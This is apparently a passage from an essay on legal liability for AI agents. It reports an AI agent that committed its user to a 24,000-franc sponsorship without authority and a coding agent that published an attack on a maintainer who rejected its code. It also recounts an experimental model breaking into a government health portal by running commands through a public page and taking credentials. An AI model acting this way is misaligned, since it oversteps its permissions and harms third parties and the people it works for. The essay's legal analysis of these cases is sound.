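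| Type of interaction | Example | Rule Yao borrows | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A calculator gives a wrong sum | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaboration: the human sets the goal and the AI picks the means | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, and perhaps a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority |
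| Collaboration: the AI advises and the human acts | The brief with invented cases | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The chatbot that encourages self-harm | Frolic and detour, then product liability | The developer |

One incident can involve several types, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step and not the whole incident. They would look for the answers to four questions in the log:

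1. Did a human set a goal?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step does this if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or lies outside the user's ordinary environment.

The first two questions separate an unauthorised means from a substituted goal. Crossing a high-risk boundary doesn't change that classification, but the agent should have asked before crossing it. Agreeing to pay 24,000 francs could therefore be a means to Heyneman's goal and still be something the agent should have checked with him.

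Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. To meet it, an agent would have to:

- describe any high-risk action and get the user's agreement before taking it;
- show how certain it is, and where its information comes from, when someone might rely on it for an important decision;
- check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially in long or sensitive interactions;
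- keep a tamper-evident record of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

A judge can find out whether a product has these features without being an expert in machine learning. Some of the features already exist in part. Coding agents, for example, often ask before using the network or running a command, but Yao points out that these checks cover technical risks and may not apply to a large payment or a factual claim about a named person.

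A confirmation step may do little good, however, if users see eighty of them in an hour. Yao accepts that users might get used to them, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. The log is also imperfect evidence, because the company with the most to lose in court often controls it. Yao would let courts hold missing or selectively kept records against that company, which seems right, because otherwise a company could protect itself by recording less.

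### Whether Heyneman owed the money

Yao's framework concerns tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but the organisers' demand for 24,000 francs depends first on whether the agreement bound Heyneman. If we apply the rules for human agents, it probably didn't bind him through actual authority, because the agent reportedly went beyond his instructions. Even if he had never mentioned money, asking a friend to get you into a conference implies permission to send emails, but not to spend $31,000.

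Apparent authority is harder to assess because it depends on what Heyneman, rather than the agent, led the businessman to believe. If Heyneman let the agent write from his address and in his name, the businessman could argue that Heyneman had presented it as able to speak for him. If the messages made clear that a program was writing them, relying on a promise of that size would have been less reasonable. These are American rules, and a Swiss court might apply different ones.

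Yao applies the contractor rule to Heyneman's claim against the companies behind the agent. Heyneman chose the goal, while the agent chose the contacts, the negotiating position and the terms. The developer or deployer may be liable if the software let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman knowingly gave the agent a general power to make contracts, a court could reduce what he recovers to account for his own carelessness.

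This is a fair way to divide the fault, but Heyneman might struggle to win such a case. American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages to someone who has lost only money, so the outcome would depend largely on Tasklet's terms of service.

### The attack on the maintainer

The coding agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent submitted a change for a minor performance issue that the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to its attack.

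In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that the agent was active continuously for 59 hours and published its 1,100-word attack on him eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time. But it doesn't show whether the operator had earlier told the agent to retaliate against anyone who obstructed it. Shambaugh thinks this question matters less than people suppose, because he considers either answer bad news.

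An operator's instructions matter a good deal in law. An operator who told an agent to smear anyone who rejected its code would be in much the same position as someone who paid a person to do it. If the operator gave only harmless instructions, a court would have to decide whether the smear was still part of the agent's job.

Judged by Yao's own questions, the attack looks more like a bad means that the agent should have had to confirm, although Yao thinks the agent moved towards autonomous drift when it wrote it. A human had set a goal, and the operator had let the agent blog. Shambaugh believes the post was an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and if the log supports him, the post can be traced back to that goal. An employee who smeared a customer to get a sale might, like the bouncer, still be doing his job.

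Yao holds that the developer or deployer may be primarily liable if the system could publish harmful claims without review. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the system and whether he ignored warning signs. In this case the operator had taken on much of the developer's role. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which users host themselves. In a later post, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator describes using models from several providers with minimal supervision. Someone who assembles an agent like this has much more control over its permissions than Heyneman had over Tasklet's product, so he should take more of the blame.

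At first Shambaugh couldn't have sued the agent's owner, because nobody knew who he was, and when the owner did come forward, he stayed anonymous. Shambaugh wants rules that make it possible to trace agents to their owners. Without such rules, a victim may have no one to sue, however carefully a court would divide the fault.

### Whether it would pay to be vague

The contractor rule could give users an incentive to leave their instructions vague. If the restaurant owner who wants a better online rating tells her agent which sites to use and what to post, she has controlled the means and is liable for them. If she says only "get our rating above 4.5 by Christmas", she has controlled only the result, and liability for any fake reviews tends to move to the developer. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated far more when they could set a dial towards profit than when they had to write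 explicit rules, so the law would reward the kind of instruction that made cheating easiest.

Yao can reply that hiring a contractor doesn't excuse the hirer's own misconduct. A homeowner who knowingly picks a dangerously incompetent decorator is liable for picking him. Courts also make exceptions for especially dangerous work, such as demolition, so that people can't avoid liability by paying someone else to do it. The restaurant owner who suspects that her agent will post fake reviews is similarly at fault for letting it continue, even if her instructions were brief.

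Her suspicion won't appear in the log, and she can deny that she had any. A court can partly solve this problem by asking what a reasonable restaurant owner would have expected. The Reasonable Agent standard would help more, because the agent would have to ask her before posting the reviews, and the log would record her answer.

The comparison between using an AI agent and hiring a contractor is also doubtful. Under the Restatement, a worker can be an employee if the principal has the *right* to control how he works, even if she never uses that right. A user who can narrow an agent's permissions, correct it halfway through a job and switch it off usually has more control than a homeowner has over a decorator. The decorator also has other customers and his own tools. If courts compared AI agents with employees instead, users couldn't reduce their liability by giving vague instructions.

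That would be harsh on private users, who can't test an agent or spread the cost of its mistakes as a business can. A sensible compromise would be to hold businesses liable for their agents as employers are for their employees, and to hold private users liable only when they have been careless. Heyneman, who was using an agent to promote his startup, would be a borderline case.

### A contractor nobody can sue

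An AI agent doesn't quite fit either role. In American law, agency requires both parties to consent, and the agent then owes the principal duties such as loyalty and care. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated.

Letting the homeowner off is fairer because the injured passer-by can sue the decorator, who may be insured. A human assistant who agreed to the sponsorship without authority might have to compensate the organisers for implying that he had it. Software has no money, and nobody can sue it. So if the contractor rule protects the user, someone else has to be liable in the contractor's place.

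Yao compares the developer to a firm that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools and put no limits on them. But under this comparison, the contractor rule explains only why the user isn't automatically liable. The case against the developer is that it designed a bad product, and a court could reach that conclusion without the contractor analogy.

The comparison with a frolic has a similar weakness. Unlike the driver who goes to the coast, a drifting chatbot has no purposes of its own outside its work and can't pay for the damage. Yao uses the old rules only to sort out which people and companies should pay. The rules can be useful for that if courts don't assume there is always a responsible agent between those parties and the harm.

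The agent that attacked Shambaugh later posted a comment objecting that an employer can discipline a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight, and its comparison is wrong because an operator can also revoke an agent's access or delete the agent.

### California's bar on blaming autonomy

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend the case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces the new section.

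Defendants in tort cases can sometimes argue that an independent event broke the chain of causes between their conduct and the harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill is meant to stop them from basing this argument on an AI system's independence, for instance when the system misdiagnoses a patient or produces a defamatory statement.

The bar doesn't make anyone liable, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. The section preserves all other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant point to the fault of "any other person or entity". If Heyneman sued Tasklet in California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a purchase, or that he should have set a spending limit.

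Defendants may still be able to raise part of the barred argument through evidence about foreseeability. *AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's discussion of the bill, says that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers can't foresee, which many defendants would like to prove. Courts will have to distinguish a company that had no reason to expect a danger from one that released a system knowing it was unpredictable.

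A defendant who can't blame the AI may also try harder to blame the user or the victim. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, some participants shifted fault to the user or the victim when they learned that an AI couldn't bear any. The statute allows a defendant to argue this, though a court would presumably want evidence that the user or victim had been careless.

The statute leaves open whether an AI system can choose a harmful step by itself. It only prevents the people who built or used the system from using that choice as a complete defence.

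### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI built the model, set its task and ran it, so no separate user could share the blame.

OpenAI trains its models on a broad range of research questions so that they learn to find and interpret public information. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the model had to find out how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. The model in this case was an experimental one for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products.

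Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The model had already failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then found that it could make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

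According to OpenAI, the model was looking for the spending figures throughout, so the hacking was an unauthorised means rather than a new goal. An employee who picked the lock of a filing room to finish a report for his boss could similarly claim to be doing his job, however badly, and his employer might have to pay for the damage.

It is less clear what the models were allowed to do at some of the other agencies. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that in Victoria OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to download survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible. In New South Wales, a model used credentials supplied by a public crime map to retrieve system settings and logs. Even if a log shows which key an agent used, it can't show whether the agency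 meant the public to use the key that way.

OpenAI did answer for the Medicare breach, though slowly. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and then used an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the next afternoon. After the prime minister revealed the breach, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he apologised again and said staff could now step in immediately and stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to.

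In its email, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia needed to know which account was true to secure its systems.

An apology doesn't establish that OpenAI is legally liable. The Australian government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the company's initial disclosure inadequate. It calls for regulation with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" and recommends that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents within a set time. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.
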